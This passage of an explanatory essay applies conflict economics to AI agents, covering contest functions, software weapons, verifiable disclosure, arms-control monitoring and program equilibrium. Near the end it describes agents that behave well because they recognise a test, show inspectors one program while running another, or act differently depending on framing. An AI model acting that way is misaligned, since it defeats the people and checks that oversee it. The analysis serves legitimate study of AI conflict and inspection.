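Models can also be inconsistent more systematically, making different choices depending on how someone describes the situation. Sol treated a fork and a continuation differently. In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of the open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. Training on a wide range of texts and roles may encourage this, since it rewards a model for working out what kind of scene it is in and behaving accordingly. A rival that doesn't know which description the other side has received can't predict whether that side will back down. This uncertainty acts like private information about resolve, making fights more likely even if average arming stays the same. Perrault and Wilder expect developers to train more stable dispositions into future agents,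 because an agent that works for months on its own is of little use if its conduct depends on phrasing.

Copies of an AI agent are more likely than people to share the same mistakes. If a thousand citizens each misjudge a threat independently, some of their errors cancel out, and the average of their judgements may be close to right. But when Anthropic started 30 agents on the same project at the same moment, 18 gave a code branch the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. A group of copies that overestimated its rival could therefore overarm, with no dissenting members to hold it back.

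## Does the link between arms and winning stay fixed?

Even if a group of agents shares one goal and judges its rival correctly, it may not know how much its arms will improve its chance of winning. Conflict economics represents this link with a contest function, which the modeller fixes before the rivals make any choices. A fixed function is acceptable for tank warfare, because the technology of land war usually changes slowly compared with the time it takes to build an army. But rivals that fight with software and do their own research could change the function while they compete.

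### Ratio and difference

The ratio form describes battles in which luck multiplies strength, and m is higher when luck varies less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that m is 1 if luck follows an exponential distribution. A side with twice the arms loses only when its rival's luck is more than twice as good as its own. That happens a third of the time at m = 1 and 3% of the time at m = 5.

Luck might instead add or subtract an amount that doesn't depend on the size of the forces. With a suitable distribution, this gives the logistic form, in which only the difference in arms matters:

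p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G2 − G1)))

The constant k plays the part of m. Ten tanks against five now give the same odds as a thousand against 995.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought the ratio form suited a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He thought the difference form suited places with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. Under the difference form, an unarmed side keeps some chance of holding on to its goods, whereas under the ratio form it loses everything to a rival with a single gun.

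This changes the baseline result. When two sides are equally armed, an extra unit of arms raises the chance of winning by k/4, however many arms they already hold. Setting the gain equal to the loss, as before, gives

(k/4) × (2R − 2G) = 1/2, and so G = R − 1/k.

With R = 100 and k = 0.02, each side puts 50 into arms, the same as in the ratio form with m = 1. But if k is 0.01 or less, neither side arms, even with no one to enforce peace.

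Growth also has a different effect than under the ratio form. If both sides' resources double to 200 and k stays at 0.02, each side's arming triples to 150 and each still ends with 50 goods, so all the extra wealth goes into weapons. Under the ratio form, arming would only double. With k = 0.01, two rivals with resources of 100 each don't arm at all, but if each has 200, each puts 100 into arms. An unarmed peace between small agents could therefore end simply because both had grown.

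One side may also give up under the logistic form. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to the first side and 100 to the second. The first side spends 66 on arms, while the second spends nothing and still has a 7% chance of winning the prize.

### What the battle data show

In the ratio form, most of the result depends on m. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 doubles the share of resources that equal rivals in the baseline model put into arms, from 33% to 67%. (In the contest for a fixed prize, equal rivals have no stable pair of choices above m = 2, because each would spend more on arms than it expected to win. The baseline model doesn't have this problem.)

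In 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of a contest function, although *On the Production of Victory* (2002) had already related the size of forces to success in battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that force size mattered throughout. In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) estimated m at about 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. The table shows the baseline model's results for both estimates, with R = 100.

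| m | Chance of winning with twice the arms | Arming by each side | Goods each side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 33 | 67 |
| 0.70 (seventeenth century) | 62% | 41 | 59 |
| 1 | 67% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 67 | 33 |
| 3.42 (Second World War) | 91% | 77 | 23 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 95 | 5 |

The gap between the two estimates may reflect a difference in measurement rather than three centuries of military advances. The older data count soldiers, while the newer data compare combat power, a broader index. An index that captures more of what decides a battle leaves less of the outcome unexplained, so it gives a higher m even if the fighting is the same. Neither data set measures what the arms cost.

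Hwang also compared the two forms on the older battles. The ratio form correctly predicted the winner 67.6% of the time and the difference form 65.4%. Hwang then estimated a more general formula, with a parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which favours the ratio form for armies that met in battle. But the two forms differ most for rivals with few or no arms, who seldom fight battles.

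### Attack and defence

Both forms so far give equal forces equal chances. A defender behind walls usually does better than that, and modellers allow for it by weighting the arms:

p1 = φG1^m / (φG1^m + (1 − φ)G2^m)

With equal arms, side 1 wins with probability φ. Skaperdas and Vaidya use the same kind of weight for better technology or favourable geography.

In the contest for a fixed prize of 100 with m = 1, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts each side's arming from 25 to 16, because the outcome is less in doubt. In the baseline model, the same change leaves total arming at 100. The favoured side cuts its arms to 33, because arming uses up output that it will probably win, and the other side raises its arms to 67. The favoured side still wins two times in three, despite having about half as many arms.

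The baseline model also suits attack and defence badly because it puts both sides' goods at stake. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) models an attacker whose own output is safe and a defender who can only lose. Both also produce goods. If each has 100 units of resources and arms cost both the same, the paper's formulas give 31 units of arms for the attacker and 28 for the defender, much less than the baseline's 50 each. The attacker ends with 107 goods on average, so arming gains it only 7.

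Cheaper defence makes the attacker arm more. If the defender's arms cost half as much, the defender holds 42 units instead of 28, but it also has more goods left to steal, so the attacker increases its arms from 31 units to 37. At that price, the attacker's average winnings equal its spending on arms. It would do just as well if it neither armed nor attacked, but then the defender would stop arming and become an easy target.

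The defender holds more arms than the attacker whenever its arms cost less than three quarters as much as the attacker's, provided the attacker is rich enough to produce something besides arms. A poor attacker spends everything on arms. If arms cost both sides the same and the attacker has 10 units of resources to the defender's 100, the attacker spends all 10, while the defender spends 23 and wins 70% of the time. Chowdhury and Topolyan compare such attackers to cybercrime groups, which produce nothing except attacks. An AI agent with little computing power and no honest way to earn more would be in a similar position.

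States don't always arm more when attacking becomes more advantageous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose their arms and then whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need many arms to deter each other, and the wars that still occur are large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker.

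### Weapons made of software

A second tank adds to the strength of the first, but a second copy of a program that exploits a software flaw doesn't get its owner into any system that the first copy couldn't enter. The cost is in developing the program, which then works against every target that has the flaw until somebody patches the flaw.

When arms are cheap to copy, the advantage goes to whichever side organises itself to use the copies. Suppose one attacker faces ten defenders, each protecting its own prize of 100, with m = 1. The attacker's spending counts in all ten contests, while each defender pays for its own protection. The attacker then spends 83, each defender spends 8, and the attacker wins 91% of the time. If the defenders develop one defence together and copy it to all ten, the attacker and the defenders as a group each spend 250, and each side wins half the time. Total spending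 on arms triples from 165 to 500, but each defender now keeps 25 on average after its costs, compared with less than 1 before.

Patching brings in a limit that tanks don't have, because a given piece of software contains only so many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, build a simple model on this. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and patches D, also at random. The attacker can use those that the defender missed, which on average number

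A × (1 − D/N).

When attacker and defender put equal effort into finding a system's flaws, growing investment favours attack at first and defence later. If the system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can use about 9, because the defender has found mostly different ones. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, falls to 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero if each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defensive line has gaps until it is dense enough. Neither the ratio form nor the logistic form can produce this pattern, since both give equal rivals even odds at any level of spending.

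The pattern doesn't always hold. If interceptors hit 80% of incoming missiles, 2 of 10 missiles get through against 10 interceptors, and 20 of 100 get through against 100. Defenders probably can't fill the sky with interceptors densely enough to reverse this. For drone swarms, which can hover and coordinate, Garfinkel and Dafoe think a reversal is plausible but far from certain.

For software, the hopeful end of the curve depends on defenders finding flaws faster than programmers add new ones. AI speeds up both programming and the search for flaws, so it's hard to say where on the curve two AI rivals would be. Defenders benefit if both sides use similar tools, because the two sides will then tend to find the same flaws. Searching for flaws is also a form of arming, since it uses resources to defend goods. Nearly perfect software could therefore make the world very safe but take a lot of resources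 to achieve, although a patch, unlike an army, doesn't need new resources every year.

### Research that changes the formula

A new idea can be worth far more than extra effort within a fixed technology. HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message), was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

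For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. No contest function estimated from earlier attacks on HAWK would have predicted that $100,000 could buy such a large reduction.

HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no system was at risk. Larger keys would restore its security, but Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that they would make it too inefficient to compete with other schemes.

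Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June. A rival would have kept it secret, though others might soon have found it. Daan van Gent, who had been working on his own attack, thinks he was one modest step away. Another human reached similar results later that week, but Anthropic's attack was already public, so that is weaker evidence that others would have found it on their own.

The baseline model can include research of this kind. Let each side spend H on research as well as G on weapons, and let research multiply the effect of its weapons by H^r, where r measures how productive the research is. Each side's total spending on both then comes to

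G + H = m(1 + r)R / (m(1 + r) + 1).

With R = 100, m = 1 and r = 1, total arming is 67 instead of the 50 it would be without research, split equally between weapons and research. Equal discoveries cancel out, just as equal weapons do. Adding the option of research raises total arming as much as increasing m from 1 to 2 would. This assumes that each side keeps its discoveries to itself. If every discovery leaked to the rival at once, research would give no advantage, neither side would do any, and total arming would return to 50. So AI rivals would tend to arm more if they could keep their discoveries secret, and less if their code were easy to steal.

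Agents could also choose research that makes contests more or less decisive for everyone. Two equal rivals would both prefer less decisive contests (a lower m), since each ends with R/(m + 1). Unequal rivals would disagree about m. Suppose one side has 140 units of resources and the other has 60. At m = 1 each expects 50 goods despite the gap in resources, which is Hirshleifer's paradox of power. At m = 20 the poorer side puts all 60 units into arms and the richer side puts in 70. The richer side then wins 95% of the time and expects 67 goods, while the poorer side expects about 3. The richer agent would therefore have reason to fund precise, reliable weapons, and the poorer one to fund ways of hiding and causing confusion.

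Choosing to develop only defensive technology is harder. An owner can use a tool that finds software flaws either to patch them or to exploit them, and a rival watching the research can't easily tell which the owner intends.

### When the outcome is predictable

AI agents might forecast a fight far better than generals can. In the extreme case, the stronger side is certain to win. Hirshleifer identifies this case as the limit of the ratio form as m grows without bound. Equal rivals in the baseline model would then put everything into arms, because if both put in less, either could take the whole pot by adding one more unit.

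Forecasting raises m only if it works while the agents are still choosing their arms, when each can see how much more it would take to turn defeat into victory. Suppose instead that two agents arm first, and only afterwards learn about the terrain, the weather and the bugs in each other's weapons. They can then compute the winner exactly, but they knew none of this when they chose their arms. An extra unit of arms therefore improved their chances by as much as it would have without the forecast, and they still arm with 50 at m = 1.

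Predictability raises arming between closely matched rivals but can lower it between unequal ones. Suppose the prize is fixed at 100 and the weaker side can build only 10 units of arms. At m = 1, the stronger side builds 22. If the larger force is certain to win, the stronger side never needs to build much more than 10.

Rivals who trust the same forecast can avoid fighting, at least if both sides will honour the result. They can run the simulation, divide the goods according to the forecast and save whatever the war would have destroyed. But they still arm as heavily as if they expected to fight, because each rival gains a larger share by arming more. With m = 20, each puts 95 into arms, and they peacefully divide the 10 goods that remain.

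Splitting the gain from peace equally helps less than it did when contests were uncertain. If half the goods would survive a war, rivals who follow this rule arm with 33 at m = 1 and 91 at m = 20. Even if only a tenth would survive, they arm with 9 at m = 1 and 67 at m = 20.

The agents might also simulate the arms race. Two equal rivals would learn that they would arm equally and split the goods evenly, so they could agree to that split now without buying any arms. But once they had agreed, either side could arm for real and demand a new forecast.

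## If agents could read each other's code, would they arm less?

A forecast that two rivals both trust is only as good as the information behind it, and each side may gain by hiding or exaggerating its strength. This private information is one of Fearon's two main explanations for war. AI agents might remove it by showing each other their code. That would be verifiable disclosure, which means revealing private information in a form the other side can check.

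States already reveal some private information to their rivals. Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have often found easy ways to prove what they could do. In 1887, for example, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations. An AI agent could go much further and hand over a complete copy of itself. That would make bluffing harder, so wars that start from a bluff should be rarer. But the agents might not arm less, because the rivals in the baseline model already know everything about each other and still put half their resources into arms.

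### An inspection that rewards strength

A small example separates the two effects. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published model. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Side 2 has a 0.3 chance of winning a war if it is weak and a 0.7 chance if it is strong, and only side 2 knows which it is. Fighting is therefore worth 0.2 to a weak side 2 and 0.6 to a strong one. Side 1 makes a single offer, and side 2 either accepts it or goes to war.

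Side 1 could offer 0.6, which side 2 will accept whether it is weak or strong. That leaves side 1 with a certain 0.4. Or it could gamble on an offer of 0.2, which only a weak side 2 will accept. If the gamble works, side 1 keeps 0.8. If it fails, side 1 has to fight a strong opponent, which is worth 0.2. When side 1 thinks that side 2 is strong with probability z, the low offer is worth

0.8 × (1 − z) + 0.2 × z = 0.8 − 0.6z

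on average. This is more than 0.4 whenever z is below 2/3, so side 1 gambles, and risks war, unless it thinks strength quite likely.

If side 1 inspects side 2 before making its offer, it offers 0.2 to a weak side 2 and 0.6 to a strong one. Both types accept, so there is no war. The table shows how inspection changes the value of being strong, taking side 1's beliefs as given.

| | Weak side 2 gets | Strong side 2 gets | Gain from strength | War |
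|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, z below 2/3 | 0.2 | 0.6, by fighting | 0.4 | If side 2 is strong |
| No inspection, z above 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Never |
| Inspection | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Never |

If side 1 would have gambled without inspection, inspection prevents the war but leaves the reward for strength at 0.4, because a strong side 2 can now get by negotiating what it used to get by fighting. If side 1 would have played safe, there was no war to prevent, and side 2 had no reason to spend anything on strength, because it would get the same offer whether weak or strong. With inspection, side 1 would offer a weak side 2 less, so side 2 will spend up to 0.4 to become strong.

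The reward doesn't depend on side 1 having all the bargaining power. If the two sides split the savings from avoiding war equally, a weak side 2 gets 0.3 and a strong one gets 0.7, so the difference is still 0.4.

### When silence gives a side away

A weak side 2 would rather not let the inspectors in, but refusing may not help it. Economists call the reasoning behind this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981.

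Suppose side 2's chance of winning could be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, all equally likely. Side 2 can prove the true figure without using any resources but can't fake one, and it gets a better deal if side 1 thinks it is stronger. If side 2 never proved anything, side 1 would assume the average, 0.5, so side 2 does better by proving a figure of 0.6 or 0.7. Silence then implies a figure of 0.5 or less, with an average of 0.4, so side 2 would also prove a figure of 0.5. That lowers the average implied by silence to 0.35, so side 2 would prove a figure of 0.4 too. Side 2 therefore stays silent only if its figure is 0.3, and side 1 learns as much as it would from an inspection, even though disclosure is voluntary.

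This fails if the side that learns the information can use it to take all the gains from a deal. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she values a good, and then has to pay exactly that much. The strong side 2 in the worked example is in the same position. It gets 0.6 whether it proves its strength and accepts the resulting offer or keeps quiet and fights. Since it gains nothing from disclosure, wars could continue even though inspection is free. If the two sides instead split the savings from avoiding war, it would get 0.7 by proving its strength, so it would disclose. Ali and colleagues show that when disclosure brings no such gain, almost any amount of it can be stable, from none to all. Whether agents that can prove their strength do so therefore depends partly on how they bargain.

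It can also break down if the other side has only a few options, as Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, explain. Suppose that side 1 can only attack or hold off, and that it holds off if it thinks side 2 has on average at least a 0.6 chance of winning. The three strongest types can all prove just that their chance is "0.5 or more". The average of the three is 0.6, so side 1 holds off, and the stronger two gain nothing by saying more. A side with a 0.5 chance is then safe without having to buy the extra arms that would take it to 0.6. (Full disclosure would be stable here too.)

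Side 2's silence is weaker evidence that it is hiding something if proof takes a lot of resources, or if side 1 isn't sure that side 2 could prove anything. Both are likely between AI agents. If nobody can interpret an honest agent's weights, other agents can't distinguish it from one with something to hide.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Even a strong side may refuse inspection if it would reveal more than its strength. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), country 1 doesn't know how strong country 2's army is, or in which of two places country 2 has a weak point. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it doesn't attack when both are equally likely. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also find the weak point. A strong country 2 therefore keeps them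 out, and if country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes a low offer and the two go to war.

Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligence, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, points out that unravelling would work again if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point. The essay adds that it may be hard to restrict what an inspection reveals.

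DiGiovanni and Clifton's own solution is conditional disclosure. Each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device before acting. The device determines whether to disclose its owner's private information and what to do afterwards. It discloses only to a device that will disclose in return and carry out an agreed settlement, which can include leaving the weak point alone. A side that submits any other device gets no information and faces punishment.

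DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such devices, a settlement can be stable if it is feasible and gives each side, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure for itself while the others punished it. These include settlements that waste nothing on war. Verification removes a restriction in an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges. Players in that theorem could make conditional commitments but couldn't verify each other's claims, so a settlement also had to leave nobody with a reason to lie.

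The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agents must be able to prove their private information and examine each other's devices, and the devices must be binding. The agents must also start from the same estimate of how likely each kind of opponent is, and share a source of randomness that they all trust. A device must be able to hide information from a cheat, because the punishment may work only if the cheat doesn't know what it faces.

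The devices in the proof also cooperate only with the exact devices they expect, so they would punish an agent that wrote the same promises in slightly different code. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote a program that simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

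The theorem takes the agents' strength as given, so none of this determines how much they arm. In the worked example, a stable settlement could give side 2 a share of 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, so it would still gain 0.4 from being strong. Another would give it 0.6 either way, as long as side 1 thinks side 2 is at least as likely to be strong as weak. (Otherwise side 1 would expect more from a war than the remaining 0.4.) Side 2 would then gain nothing from being strong, so it would stop building up its strength, and side 1 would soon have no reason to keep offering 0.6 to an opponent that was almost certainly weak.

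### Watching for cheating

Inspections can also show whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit on arms. This is the best reason to expect that transparent agents would arm less. Rivals that can't enforce a limit in court may be able to enforce it by watching each other and responding to violations.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could arm and a rival that wants to prevent it. In each period the first state can secretly invest k in a weapons programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the rival still detects the attempt with probability τ. Let D be what the state gains by becoming armed, and let S be the total amount that the two save by having a deal. The rival can offer up to S as a reward for compliance and withdraw it if it catches the state cheating. Leaving aside any discounting of the future, the deal can hold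 if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λD − k.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With S = 10, D = 40, k = 2 and λ = 0.2, the rival has to detect at least half of all attempts. If the programme succeeds in a quarter of periods instead of a fifth, the rival has to detect 73%.

Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring reveals nothing except cheating, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would be no better off than if there had never been one, because its rival would know immediately and respond as it would have without a deal. If both states keep the deal, they save the cost of the arms.

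That result assumes that a state can't get far with its weapons before its rival can react. As λ approaches 1, τ drops out of the inequality, so better detection no longer helps. λ would be close to 1 for an agent that could write a new cyber weapon between inspections. Such agents would have to monitor each other more or less continuously.

In practice, monitoring reveals a lot besides cheating, which creates what Coe and Vaynman call the trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection must be thorough enough to assure one side that the other is complying, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep to the deal. Sometimes no inspection meets both conditions.

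Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections were therefore never thorough enough to convince the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also covered arms that each could monitor from outside.

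The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings themselves, so the cases don't establish how often the trade-off prevented a deal. But they do show that it affected very different states with very different weapons.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to make and hard to tell from civilian goods, and for sites where a state keeps other secrets. An AI agent seems to be an extreme case of both. It may attack with the same skills it uses to fix software, and its plans, its weaknesses and the lowest offer it would accept may all be stored in the same weights and memory.

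AI agents might, however, have a remedy that states lack, because a copy of an agent can be deleted after it inspects a rival, while a human inspector can't forget what she has seen. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents have agreed to disclose, and if either tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. The report could be as short as "complies" or "doesn't comply". If rivals could build a box that both trusted, they could monitor arms limits that states have had to reject because the inspections would be too intrusive.

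### When better information raises arming

Without an agreed limit on arms, openness can make arming more attractive, so rivals often prefer secrecy. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) analyzes a model in which states begin with no private information, choose how much to arm and then bargain. It shows that the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war.

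The worked example behaves in this way once side 2 can choose its own strength. Suppose that arming to become strong costs 0.1 and that side 1 can't see whether side 2 has armed. If side 1 were certain that side 2 had armed, it would offer 0.6, and side 2 would do better not to arm. If side 1 were certain that side 2 hadn't armed, it would offer 0.2, and side 2 would do better to arm. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random. Side 2 arms two thirds of the time, side 1 makes the low offer a quarter of the time, and war breaks out one time in six.

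With inspection, side 2 always arms, because it gets 0.5 if it arms (0.6 minus the 0.1 cost of arms) and only 0.2 if it doesn't. Wars stop, but average spending on arms rises by half, from 0.067 to 0.1. This increase equals what the two sides save by not fighting, and they end with the same amounts as without inspection, 0.4 for side 1 and 0.5 for side 2.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion about a small country that may have built advanced weapons and a big one that might attack it. Some leaders of the big country would attack only if they knew that the small one was unarmed. If inspectors always revealed the truth, the small country couldn't hide that it was unarmed, so it would have a strong reason to arm. If it could keep inspectors out, doubt about its weapons would give it some protection even if it had none. Saddam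 Hussein seems to have relied on this doubt. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected the suggestion that he should remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies.

Whether secrecy reduces arming in this model depends on the cost of weapons. If they are so expensive that the small country wouldn't buy them even without secrecy, the big country gains nothing by allowing it. If they are very cheap, the small country will probably buy them anyway. At prices in between, doubt about whether the small country is armed can substitute for weapons, and secrecy can leave both countries better off.

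Talks that make peace easier can also encourage arming, because they make it less dangerous to enter a dispute well armed. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of this effect. Direct peace talks reduce the chance of war between rivals of given strength, but once the rivals adjust their arms to the prospect of talks, war is more likely than it would be without them. In the same model, a certain kind of mediation can settle disputes once they arise and also keep arming to a minimum. A box that reported a recommended settlement, without revealing how strong each side was, might do the same for AI agents.

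Rivals may share information about the prize instead of their strength. *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd 2003) studies a contest over a prize of uncertain value, using the ratio formula with m = 1. The two sides spend less in total when only one knows the value than when both or neither do. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth 40 or 160. If both sides know which, each spends 10 on the small prize and 40 on the large one, an average of 25. If neither knows, each also spends 25.

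If only side 1 knows what the prize is worth, it spends 7.5 on the small prize and 37.5 on the large one, while side 2 spends 22.5 either way. Both sides therefore spend 22.5 on average. Side 2 wins slightly more than half the time, because side 1 concentrates its spending on the large prize. If an exchange of information told side 2 the prize's value, average spending would rise by 11%. Neither side has secrets about its strength in this contest, so the result applies most directly to agents that disagree about the value of what they are competing for.

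Openness between rivals can make a technology race either safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can go faster by cutting safety, at the risk of a disaster that would harm both. The model measures disaster risk rather than arms spending, but cutting safety, like arming, sacrifices something valuable to get ahead. When each state can see how capable the other is, they take fewer risks if their capabilities are far apart and more if they are close.

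Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. Take one unit of capability to be the amount a state would have to give up to make the technology perfectly safe. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, and losing to the rival is worth only a tenth as much as winning, a leader with an advantage of 0.45 accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one with an advantage of 0.09 accepts a 90% chance. When luck plays a larger part, cutting safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open races are then safer than secret ones. But states that don't know even their own capabilities are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

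Secrecy raised arming in the missile race of the late 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An inspection could have revealed the mistake much earlier. But the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the fear of being behind can't have been its only reason for building them.

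Other work on technology races suggests that the effect of transparency depends on what it reveals. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms developing a technology that could cause a common disaster. When the danger is high relative to the profits, each firm would like to stop if and only if the others do. If the firms can't monitor each other properly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out for the others to stop first. It therefore helps if firms can see that a rival has stopped. Seeing that a rival has made a breakthrough may do harm, because in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages states to race for it, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases.

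### What reading an AI system doesn't reveal

Most of these models assume that an inspection reveals the truth. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Inspectors of AI systems could make both mistakes. Reading a neural network is much less informative than reading an ordinary program, because the network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Even a model's developers can't reliably predict from its weights what it will do in a new situation. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained by different developers would understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. Clifton adds that an agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

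Running a copy of the agent to test it can mislead inspectors. In Perrault and Wilder's experiments, GPT 5.6 Sol treated a "fork" of itself differently from a "continuation", so a test that used one word would not have shown how it treated the other. An agent may also behave well because it recognises the test. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoided this by never telling their program whether it was in a simulation or the real game. A simple program has no other way to tell, but an advanced agent could look for clues in almost anything the inspectors showed it.

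Access to a design doesn't guarantee an accurate view of its strength either. The experts who reviewed HAWK could see the whole scheme but missed the weakness that Claude Mythos Preview found. Two agents that exchanged code might therefore learn very different amounts from it. The agent that was better at finding flaws would learn ways to attack the other, which gives the less skilled agent a good reason to refuse the exchange.

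An agent may also show its rival one program and run another, which DiGiovanni and Clifton count among the main obstacles to their scheme. A chip that signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded would help, but the rival would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and know that the agent wasn't running different software elsewhere or planning to replace the inspected version later. Showing genuine code may also give away the private information in it before the rival has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in separate parts, so that an agent can reveal the code that governs its strategy without revealing the code that contains its private information.

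Much of an agent's strength may lie outside its code, because it also depends on chips, electricity, money, allies, stolen passwords and unpublished software flaws. An agent's goals may lie outside its code too. In Anthropic's experiment with three copies of Claude on one machine, only their instructions set them against each other. To find out how well armed a rival was, an inspector would have to search its data centres and accounts as well as its code. Those searches would involve the same trade-off between transparency and security as inspections of military bases.

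Clifton thinks that agents could become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can examine a rival's inner workings or design a more transparent successor. Building such a successor might also take more time than an agent in a close race can spare.

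## Could AI agents bind themselves not to arm?

Openness alone doesn't stop rivals from arming, because they still can't enforce an agreement. They need a binding commitment, which is a promise or threat that its maker can't break. An AI agent might make one by writing the promise or threat into its own code and letting its rival read the code.

### Disarmament as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose each side in the baseline model has 100 units of resources and must either spend 50 on arms or not arm. If neither arms, they share 200 goods equally. If only one arms, it takes all 150. If both arm, each has an even chance of winning all 100. The table gives side 1's payoff first.

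| | Side 2 doesn't arm | Side 2 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 doesn't arm | 100, 100 | 0, 150 |
| Side 1 arms | 150, 0 | 50, 50 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Arming raises a side's own payoff by 50 and lowers its rival's by 100, whatever the rival does, so both sides arm.

A one-sided promise doesn't help, because if side 1 binds itself never to arm, side 2 arms and takes everything. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no unconditional promise leads to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but conditional promises can. If each side binds itself to stay unarmed only if the other does the same, neither gains by arming, because arming releases the other from its promise.

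Each promise depends on the other. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how computer programs can solve this problem. Each owner submits a program, which reads the other programs' code and then chooses an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no owner gains by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares texts. In the arming game, it would stay unarmed if the other program's code was identical to its own, and arm otherwise. If both owners submit it, each gets 100. An owner who submits anything else faces an armed rival and gets 50 at most, so neither has a reason to change. (Two earlier researchers, Howard and McAfee, had each described the same program.)

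The two programs must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program would defect against a copy of itself that differed only in one comment. This matters less for two rivals who can agree on a text, as states do when they write a treaty, than for agents that meet as strangers. But even the rivals' agreement would lapse whenever one side updated its software.

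### Proof instead of matching text

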